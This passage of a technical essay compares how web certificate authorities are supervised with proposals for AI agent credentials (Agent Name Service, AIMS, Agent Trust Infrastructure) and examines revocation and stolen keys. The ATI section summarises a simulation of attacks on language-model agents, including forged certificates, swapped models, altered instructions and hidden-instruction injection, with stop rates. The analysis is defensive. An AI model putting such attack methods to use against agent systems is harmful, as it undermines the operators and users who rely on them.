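Let's Encrypt, which most websites now use, would be even harder to remove. Its certificates last 90 days or less, so a ban on new ones would affect all its sites within three months. Many sites could switch automatically, but only if their owners had already set up a second authority. The remaining authorities also might not have the capacity to serve them all. A supervisor of agent issuers should therefore require large issuers to rehearse moving their agents to a second issuer every year, and to publish the results.

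### Entrust and distrust by date

Google announced in June 2024 that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from Entrust, although nobody had broken into the company. According to FileHippo's *Google cuts ties with Entrust in Chrome over trust issues* (2024), Google said several years of incident reports had "eroded confidence" in Entrust's competence, reliability and integrity. Keyfactor's *Google’s Distrust in Entrust* quotes Google's complaint about "unmet improvement commitments". Sectigo, a competitor of Entrust, mentions very late revocations in *Google to distrust Entrust SSL/TLS certificates* (2024). No single lapse would have justified removal, so Google's case depended on the public incident reports that Entrust had been required to write.

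Google first set the cut-off at 31 October and later moved it to 11 November. Chrome rejects any certificate whose earliest log timestamp is after the cut-off, even if Entrust wrote an earlier start date. Certificates logged before the cut-off work until they expire. The logs set the timestamps, so Entrust could not have backdated a certificate as WoSign did.

Website certificates could then last up to 398 days, so the last of Entrust's old ones would have expired by mid-December 2025. With 47-day certificates, the old ones will all expire in less than seven weeks. Entrust stopped acting as a root authority and arranged to offer its customers certificates through SSL.com, another authority, according to SSL2BUY. In early 2025 it sold its public certificate business to Sectigo.

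Distrusting only the certificates issued after a cut-off date has gaps. When Google set a cut-off for two other authorities in 2025, it acknowledged that website owners could delay the effect by getting a new certificate just before that date. Google's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* explains that a company can also override the cut-off on its own computers. Because a cut-off leaves earlier certificates trusted, it does not suit a stolen key. Chrome did not rely on a cut-off for eMudhra's weak keys and blocked them outright.

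A cut-off date for new certificates works well when an authority is winding down. In July 2026 Chrome told the Spanish authority Firmaprofesional that one of its roots broke a new rule because it was not used only for websites. The incident report by clopez (2026), in *Firmaprofesional*, shows that the company had twice confirmed that it understood Chrome's rules and intended to comply, but had not answered three requests for feedback or progress. It accepted a cut-off of 30 September and moved its website certificates to DigiCert before then. Its 948 old website certificates could keep working in Chrome until they expired.

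The web's method would hardly benefit agent credentials that last an hour. All agents with credentials from a removed issuer would stop working within an hour of the cut-off, so the supervisor would have to notify operators beforehand. Operator credentials that last for weeks could follow the web's method if public logs record them.

### Whether browser makers should hold this power

The best argument for root programs is that they acted when others did not. WoSign's auditors missed serious failures, and Symantec's partners kept issuing certificates for years. In both cases, the threat that finally mattered was losing access to browser users.

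A few companies hold the power to remove issuers, and one of them, Google, also runs one of the largest certificate authorities. In *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, a Let's Encrypt forum thread started by sahsanu, one user wondered whether Google's plans for its own authority had influenced its treatment of Symantec. Another thought Symantec's rule-breaking was the likelier reason. The documents support the second view, since Mozilla also investigated and published evidence that outsiders could check. Chrome's withdrawal of P-256 will also affect Google's own authority the most.

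The lack of outside appeal is a more serious weakness. Mozilla may remove a root "at any time and for any reason", and an authority that objects can appeal only to another committee within the Firefox project. An authority could go to court, but it would probably lose most of its customers before a judge decided.

Root programs can also disagree about whether to trust an issuer. Of the major programs, only Microsoft's trusted Fina. A government could settle such disagreements and offer a proper appeal, but the eIDAS dispute showed why many researchers don't want governments to overrule browser makers.

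A body that supervises issuers of agent credentials should act as quickly as the root programs do and publish its evidence, as Mozilla did. It should not issue credentials, and it should have an independent appeal panel. The panel could order that a removed issuer be reinstated, but the removal should normally stay in effect during the appeal.

### Who could supervise agent issuers

A website whose certificate authority loses Chrome's trust has to find another authority or lose most of its visitors. Google can impose this without asking the website or its visitors. With agents, the airline's server checks the credential, and each airline, shop and hospital chooses which issuers to accept. If one airline drops an issuer, that issuer's customers can still use the other airlines.

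Companies such as Cloudflare and Akamai may be the closest equivalent to browsers, since they receive requests on behalf of many websites and already filter out unwanted automated traffic. If they rejected an issuer's credentials, agents using those credentials would lose access to much of the web at once. But their customers can change the filters, and agents can reach many business systems without passing through these companies' networks.

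At the other end of the connection, cloud and AI model providers could refuse to run agents that use a bad issuer, but a dishonest operator could move to another provider or run the agent at home. Providers that issue credentials to their own agents would also be judging competing issuers.

For purchases, payment networks are in the strongest position to supervise issuers, because their contracts already bind merchants and banks. A network could refuse payments from agents whose issuer it had removed. This would not stop an agent from copying medical records, and the networks have cut off lawful customers before.

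A standards body could write the rules and approve auditors, but it would have no more power to enforce them than the CA/Browser Forum has. A regulator could fine an issuer or close it, and courts could review the decision. However, the regulator would have no authority abroad, and it would probably act too slowly when a key is stolen.

None of these can fully replace the browsers. A workable arrangement would be for an independent body to publish a signed list of approved issuers that filtering companies, payment networks and makers of server software all use by default. The default matters because most airlines will never review issuers themselves. Their software should fetch the list every few minutes.

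Contracts could supply much of the missing pressure to reject removed issuers. An airline could agree to reject an issuer's credentials within an hour of its removal from the trusted list. If the airline followed the list and still accepted a false credential, the issuer's insurance would cover the loss. If it ignored a removal, it would bear the loss itself. The airline would then have a financial reason to follow the list, whereas a browser user has no choice about following one.

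A contract can't bind businesses that never sign it or protect people who aren't party to it, such as a patient whose hospital accepts a false agent. A law could require hospitals and large merchants to use a supervised list of issuers, in line with the duty to check proposed by Arbel and colleagues. The law should let the supervisor choose the issuers, so that politicians can't order hospitals to accept one they favour.

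### Powers to settle before launch

Symantec could negotiate partly because nobody had decided in advance how to remove an authority of its size. A supervisor should agree on its powers with issuers and relying parties while every issuer is still small.

| Power | What to put in the contract |
|---|---|
| Admission | A witnessed key ceremony, tests of every way to request a credential, and a limit on new operators during the first year |
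| Reporting duties | A public report within 24 hours of discovering a serious failure, and 30 days' notice of any change of owner |
| Audits | An auditor whom the supervisor chooses, paid from a fund to which all issuers contribute, with the detailed results open to the supervisor |
| Graded penalties | An extra audit, then a cap on new operators, then a ban on new operators, with published reasons for each step |
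| Removal | A cut-off date for poor compliance and an immediate block for a stolen key, each with written reasons and an outside appeal |
| Transfer of customers | A second issuer that each operator has already tested, and money set aside to pay for the move |

When an issuer gives notice of a sale, the supervisor should review it again, because Mozilla and Chrome both tell certificate authorities not to assume that trust passes to a buyer. The supervisor should also publish a process for requesting exceptions, as browser makers did for SHA-1, so that an issuer with a desperate customer can ask for one instead of cheating.

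When operators move to a new issuer, it should repeat the checks on each of them. If it simply copied the old issuer's results, any false operators would move too. The removed issuer's records must also remain available for later disputes. An issuer that has lost its customers has little reason to keep paying for storage, so it should deposit encrypted copies with the supervisor while it is still in business.

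## Testing three proposals for agent identity

Someone reviewing a system for agent credentials can learn most of what matters by asking seven questions:

1. What does the credential assert?
2. Who issues it?
3. What does the issuer check before signing?
4. What happens if someone steals the issuing key?
5. Who can see what the issuer has signed?
6. How fast does a revocation take effect?
7. Who can remove the issuer?

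Designers usually answer the first three questions in detail, because the system can't work without them. The other four matter only after something has gone wrong, and the web's certificate authorities often had no answers ready. An answer is useful only if it specifies who acts and how long they have. For example, an airline can tell how long a thief can keep buying tickets if it knows that credentials expire after one hour, but not if it knows only that they are "short-lived".

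Agent Name Service, AIMS and Agent Trust Infrastructure each start from a different part of the web's system. This section tests each one with the same scenario, in which the travel company registers its booking agent, the agent contacts the airline, and the company then finds that someone has copied the agent's key.

### Agent Name Service

Agent Name Service (ANS) names each agent under a domain. The example on the project's home page is ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com, so the booking agent might be ans://v1.0.0.booking.travel.example. The travel company registers this name with a registration authority. The registration goes into a transparency log, which supplies a receipt that other people can verify.

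When the agent contacts the airline, the airline can check that the agent's identity belongs to the domain, that the registration is current, and that the caller holds the private key. The project lets each application decide what an agent may do, so the airline also needs something like an OAuth token.

After the theft, the company has to get the registration marked as no longer current. The airline will notice the change only if it looks up the current status. ANS comes with a verifier that works offline, but an offline check of a receipt can show only that the log once contained the registration, not whether it has since been cancelled, so an airline that relied on receipts alone would keep accepting the thief.

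Including the version number in the name could also cause trouble, because a company that updates its agent several times a week would presumably need a new name each time. An airline with a list of approved agents would then have to update the list constantly or match only the domain, which would let in versions it has never approved.

ANS has two strengths. Operators can change issuers without losing their agents' names, and outsiders can search the log for false registrations. But if the registration authority relies on a domain check, the attackers who took over the .gh registry in September 2026 could have registered agents under any .gh name.

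The published specifications are drafts under active development. A technical steering committee directs the project, and separate teams maintain the code. The project's legal home is LF Projects, which the Linux Foundation set up to host open-source work. Steering a specification is a different job from supervising the people who issue credentials under it, and the project's overview doesn't identify anyone who can remove a careless registration authority. It also gives no time limit for revocation and no plan for a stolen issuing key. A reviewer should look for all three in the draft specifications before accepting ANS for payments.

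Developers can run the whole registration process on their own computers and use ready-made libraries in Go, Rust and Java. This makes ANS easy to try, but it doesn't show that airlines or shops check ANS names. Website certificates became valuable because every browser checked them, and ANS needs relying parties to check its names too.

### AIMS

In February, Booth and colleagues asked how AI agents differ from other software agents. Kasselman and colleagues treat an agent as one more running program for identity purposes. Their draft describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a way of combining existing standards rather than a product or a new protocol.

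One of these standards is WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), which an IETF working group is developing to name programs and give them credentials across different systems. SPIFFE is an older and widely used standard for the same job, and a SPIFFE name is a valid WIMSE name. OAuth supplies the permissions. For the booking agent, the parts fit together like this:

1. The travel company gives the agent exactly one identifier, such as spiffe://travel.example/booking.
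2. When the program starts, the company's identity system examines it and the machine it runs on.
3. If the results satisfy the company's policy, the system issues a short-lived credential that ties a key to the identifier.
4. The traveller approves the purchase, and an OAuth server gives the agent an access token.
5. The agent proves to the airline that it holds the key and presents the token.
6. The identity system replaces the credential before it expires and can repeat the examination each time.

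AIMS doesn't prescribe how to do the examination in step 2. The evidence may come from special hardware, the cloud platform or just a statement by the operator. Kasselman and colleagues say one piece of evidence may be enough when the risk is low, while riskier uses may need several independent pieces. This flexibility is sensible within a company, which suffers the consequences of its own carelessness. It is much less useful to an airline dealing with a stranger, because two operators can both follow AIMS while only one tests anything. AIMS allows a credential to include the evidence but doesn't require it.

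Step 5 is harder than it looks because many large sites receive their traffic through an intermediary, which ends the agent's encrypted connection and opens another to the airline's server. The agent's certificate therefore never reaches the server. To address this, AIMS also lets the agent sign each request, so that the proof can pass through the intermediary with the request.

A reviewer should ask which credential format an operator has chosen, because the formats are not equally safe. A thief cannot use most of the formats in the draft without the private key. But one of SPIFFE's three formats, the JWT-SVID, is a bearer credential, so anyone who copies it can use it until it expires. The draft rejects permanent API keys partly for this reason. A JWT-SVID that lasts five minutes is far safer than a permanent key, but an airline should still refuse it for purchases.

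### How long a stolen AIMS credential lasts

Kasselman and colleagues describe short credential lifetimes as an alternative to revocation. Every credential must have an expiry time, but their rules for credentials set no maximum lifetime, so a reviewer has to get that figure from the operator.

The access token can add to that number. Suppose the credential lasts an hour, the token lasts 15 minutes, and a thief copies the agent's key and credential just after a renewal. The company notices at once and stops renewing the credential. In the 59th minute, the thief uses the old credential to get one more token. A bearer token would work until the 74th minute. At one purchase a minute, the thief gets about 74 tickets instead of 60. The company can avoid this by never letting a token outlast the credential used to get it, or, as soon as it discovers the theft, by telling the OAuth server to refuse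 the agent.

AIMS also has a monitoring and remediation layer, which changes what an agent may do based on its behaviour and the state of the system. The draft draws on standards including the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, which lets one system notify another of security events. An operator that uses the framework well could cut off the thief in seconds, if the notices arrive.

None of this helps if someone steals the key the travel company uses to sign credentials, because the thief can then issue a new credential every hour. The airline has to stop accepting that key, but the rules for credentials and provisioning don't specify how it would learn that it needs to. They also don't require a public log, so false credentials for travel.example could circulate without the travel company seeing them.

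### The status of AIMS and the argument over it

Kasselman and colleagues offered "a model" in the first version of the draft, in March 2026, and "best practices" in the July version. The WIMSE group has since adopted the draft, and the IETF's record shows that a working group document, draft-ietf-wimse-aims, had replaced it by 9 September. Adoption gives the group control of the text but doesn't make AIMS a standard. The July version was also marked "informational", a category the IETF uses for documents that don't set a standard.

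The six authors work for Amazon Web Services, OpenAI, Okta, Ping Identity, Zscaler and Defakto Security. Several of these companies could put AIMS into products that many businesses already use, so it has a better chance of adoption than most drafts.

The OAuth and WIMSE groups held a joint session at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. According to Flanagan, who writes about digital identity standards, they discussed how OAuth's identifiers have never clearly distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. AIMS needs to distinguish them too if airlines are to block one copy of an agent without blocking the rest. The travel company could add a copy number to the end of the agent's name, but the airline would need to know which part identifies the program and which part the copy.

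In their April survey, Otsuka and colleagues rated AIMS as only a partial solution and noted that the security sections of the version they assessed were unfinished. IDPro's account of the draft's origins defends the reuse of older standards on the grounds that new proposals kept reinventing token formats and basic concepts when OAuth and SPIFFE already work "at planet scale".

IDPro is right about the formats, since a new signed-token format would add bugs and solve nothing. But AIMS still gives an airline no way to decide whether to trust an unfamiliar operator's authority.

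### Agent Trust Infrastructure

In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Viet Nguyen and Mohammad Husain of California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, propose a federation without a shared root. Each organisation runs its own certificate authority, called an AgentCA. The travel company and the airline would use it as follows:

1. The two companies exchange the public keys of their AgentCAs.
2. The travel company's AgentCA signs a certificate for the booking agent. It contains the company's name, the agent's role, and an identifier computed by hashing the agent's public key.
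3. The agent signs its request and attaches the certificate.
4. The airline checks the signature and the dates. It also checks that it hasn't revoked the sender and that the AgentCA vouches only for its own company.
5. The airline confirms that its own agent is running the approved model, tools and instructions before letting it answer.
6. The airline's rules then apply to every database entry its agent tries to read or write, and a signed log records whatever they allow.

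If the travel company's key is stolen, the airline can add the agent or the whole company to its list of revoked senders.

The check on names in step 4 is the best part of the design. It prevents the travel company's AgentCA from vouching for the airline's agents, a restriction the web never managed to impose on most authorities. Nguyen and Husain argue that the main security reason for having a hierarchy is to keep authorities to their own names, so ATI, which already does this, can do without one. This underrates hierarchies a little, because a hierarchy can also remove a bad authority for everybody at once, while in ATI each partner has to find out and act for itself.

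The rules in step 6 are too crude for the booking example. In the simulation, a request from one organisation may read another's records but never change them. Selling a ticket changes the airline's records, so the airline would refuse even honest purchases. It would need permissions that allow a particular sale, which delegation tokens provide. Nguyen and Husain left these out because one program in their simulation could see every request in full, so tokens would not have changed any decision, but a real airline can't see what the traveller told the agent.

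### What the ATI simulation tested

The simulated federation had eight organisations, each with agents for university offices such as admissions and financial aid. Nguyen and Husain devised 14 attacks, most of them inside one organisation and the rest involving a second. They tested each attack with five wordings on five language models and ran every combination three times, for 75 trials per attack. They turned on the layers of checks one after another to see what each contributed. A panel of five language models judged whether each attack had been stopped.

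| Attack | Stopped before the relevant check | Stopped after it | Check added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with no credential | 20% | 100% | Identity |
| "Stolen" certificate | 56% | 100% | Trust |
| Expired certificate | 54% | 100% | Trust |
| Authority vouching for another organisation | 75% | 100% | Trust |
| Compromised partner organisation | 37% | 93% | Trust |
| Agent's model secretly replaced | 0% | 100% | Attestation |
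| Agent's instructions secretly changed | 27% | 100% | Attestation |
| Old transaction submitted again | 15% | 75% | Policy |
| One organisation ordering changes to another's records | 16% | 71% | Policy |

For the 11 attacks tested at every stage, the share stopped rose from 40% to 80%. Honest tasks succeeded about as often as before, and the checks together took roughly 174 microseconds per request. ATI wasn't designed to prevent attacks that hide instructions in the data an agent reads, and about half of these were stopped with or without it.

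In the stolen-certificate test, the trust check raised the number of attempts stopped from 42 of 75 to all 75. But the certificates it caught were forgeries issued by an authority outside the federation. A thief with the booking agent's real certificate and a copy of its private key would pass every step of the check. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that ATI can't detect stolen private keys.

The number of trials also adds less evidence than it seems to. Before the trust check was added, the outcome depended on whether the language model refused, so it was worth varying the models and wordings. The trust check is ordinary code that gives the same answer however the attacker words the request. The 75 passed trials show that this code works, but not how often real attackers would fail.

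A smaller concern is that four of the five judges were also among the models being tested, though they agreed on 96% of their votes. Results for attacks that no check addressed changed by 10 to 25 percentage points for no apparent reason, so small differences in the figures mean little. The 44-point gain from the trust check is well above that range.

### Revocation in the ATI simulation

The defence against the compromised partner was to refuse all contact with that organisation, which was the only kind of revocation in the experiment. The check itself seems to work, since it stopped 70 of 75 attempts (93%), and no judge gave a verdict in four of the other five.

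For the airline, though, this would mean turning away every customer of the travel company because someone copied one agent's key. ATI's design includes revoking a single agent, but Nguyen and Husain didn't test this, build a way to distribute revocations, or measure how long recovery takes. All eight organisations ran inside one program on one computer, so notices couldn't get lost on the way like they did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues.

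ATI's handling of its issuing key needs to change before anyone uses ATI. The same key signs both the certificates and the log, so an intruder who gets it can create false agents and then write a false log that omits them. The log also provides no way to detect that someone has deleted its latest entries. Because the key does both jobs, it has to be available whenever an agent reads or writes a record, so it can never be stored in a vault.

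A second flaw is easier to fix. The simulation stores each certificate's expiry date outside the signed data, so someone who can alter the certificate could give it a later date. Signing the date would prevent this.

Nguyen and Husain have released a separate package for real use, in which the caller also sends a signed report of the model, tools and instructions it is running. The airline would then learn something about the booking agent, whereas the simulation checked only the agent that first received a request. But the caller's own host writes the report, so a dishonest operator can put anything in it. The published results come only from the simulation.

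### The seven answers

| Question | Agent Name Service | AIMS | Agent Trust Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is asserted? | A name under a domain, with a software version in the project's example | A program's name within its operator's trust domain; an OAuth token adds permissions | The agent's key, organisation and role |
| Who issues? | A registration authority handles registration | The operator's identity system; an OAuth server issues the token | Each organisation's AgentCA |
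| What is checked before issuing? | The link to the domain; the method is not in the overview | The program and its surroundings, by any method the operator chooses | Not specified |
| What if the issuing key is stolen? | Not in the overview | Not in the rules for credentials | Partners can cut off the organisation; no procedure for replacing the key |
| Who can see issuance? | Anyone who can read the transparency log | The operator; the rules for credentials require no public log | The organisation itself; public logs are not built |
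| How fast is revocation? | Not in the overview | At expiry, with no maximum lifetime in the rules for credentials | Not specified; tested only for whole organisations |
| Who can remove an issuer? | Not in the overview | Not in the rules for credentials; each service can reject a trust domain's keys | Each partner, for itself only |

The draft specifications may fill some of the gaps in the ANS column. For AIMS, a reviewer should also check the sections on monitoring and security. In the ATI column, "not specified" means the paper contains no answer.

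The gaps are mostly in the lower half of the table. All three proposals cover how an honest agent proves who it is, and ATI goes furthest in specifying what happens when an issuer turns bad. None of the three columns gives a revocation time in minutes or hours. Without one, an airline that wanted to limit its losses from a stolen credential couldn't calculate how old its evidence may be, so it would have to set a time in its contracts.

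### NIST's advice

In August 2026, NIST described five mistakes that companies were repeating with agents: sharing credentials, keeping them valid for too long, granting overly broad access, running agents under a person's own account, and asking people for approval too often. In October, it published a post on design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

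All three proposals avoid shared credentials by giving agents their own names and keys. AIMS is closest to the rest of the August advice, since NIST recommends SPIFFE and OAuth by name and mentions WIMSE as an emerging addition. NIST wants tokens that allow only narrow actions and work only at the intended service. OAuth can provide these, while ANS leaves permissions to applications and ATI has only three fixed rules. NIST also warns that bearer tokens don't prove who is presenting them. ANS and ATI both make the caller prove that it holds a key, so AIMS is weaker on this point if an operator chooses JWT-SVIDs.

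None of the three proposals does much for someone who runs an agent on a laptop. A home user probably doesn't have the domain that ANS needs or the identity system that AIMS needs, and ATI would accept whatever the laptop reported about its own software. NIST expects agents run this way to remain common and suggests confining them to a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer.

NIST's warning about approvals applies to any design that falls back on asking the user. People who see too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading. ATI avoids asking in one difficult case, when a single request combines private records from two offices. The request could be a plot or ordinary work, so ATI lets it through and flags it for later review. This spares users constant questions, but the private data has already left by the time anyone reads the flag.

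A commenter on the August post raised a problem that affects all three designs. Repeatedly switching tools and handing work to other agents may cause an agent to drift from what the user asked for, even when every identity is known and every permission is valid. Better credentials won't prevent this, though narrow permissions limit how far the agent can drift.

The August post is mainly about how companies should manage their own agents. It doesn't discuss stolen issuing keys, public logs or the removal of issuers, so a design could follow all its advice and still fail in the same ways as DigiNotar.

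### Where each proposal fits

ANS suits operators that have a domain and want strangers to find and recognise their agents. It would be vulnerable to registry hijacks like those of 2026, and false registrations could go unnoticed in its log, as Fina's certificates for 1.1.1.1 did. An airline that accepts ANS names therefore needs the one-day delay on sudden key changes, and the operator needs to monitor the log.

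AIMS is the best choice inside one company. It also works between companies that have a contract, because they can exchange public issuing keys and agree on a maximum credential lifetime. If it fails, it will probably fail the way DigiNotar did. A thief who could use the issuing key could create agents that nobody outside the company could see, and the company would have only its own records to count them. Logging its agents' credentials would reduce this danger, as long as the airline demanded proof of logging.

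ATI fits a small group of institutions that already know each other, such as universities that exchange student records. Every pair of partners has to exchange keys, so n organisations need n(n − 1)/2 exchanges. The eight in the simulation need 28, and a thousand would need 499,500. If one of those thousand had its issuing key stolen, it would have to send a replacement to 999 partners, and the thief could keep using the old key with any partner that missed the message.

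ATI would also repeat a problem from the 2011 Comodo attack, when browser makers couldn't have cut off one reseller without distrusting a whole root. If partners can revoke only a whole organisation, they will hesitate to do it. For example, a university is unlikely to stop all student transfers from a partner because of one compromised agent in the partner's admissions office. Before joining such a federation, the university should insist on a working test that revokes a single agent over a real network, with some of the revocation notices deliberately dropped.

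An airline that sells to the public could combine parts of these designs. The travel company would have a publicly logged name under its domain, as in ANS, and would use AIMS to give each running copy of its agent a short-lived credential under that name. The airline would apply ATI's rule that no company's authority may vouch for another's agents. SPIFFE already enforces this rule, so it would need little new software. The companies would still have to agree on who can remove a bad issuer, which none of the three proposals settles.
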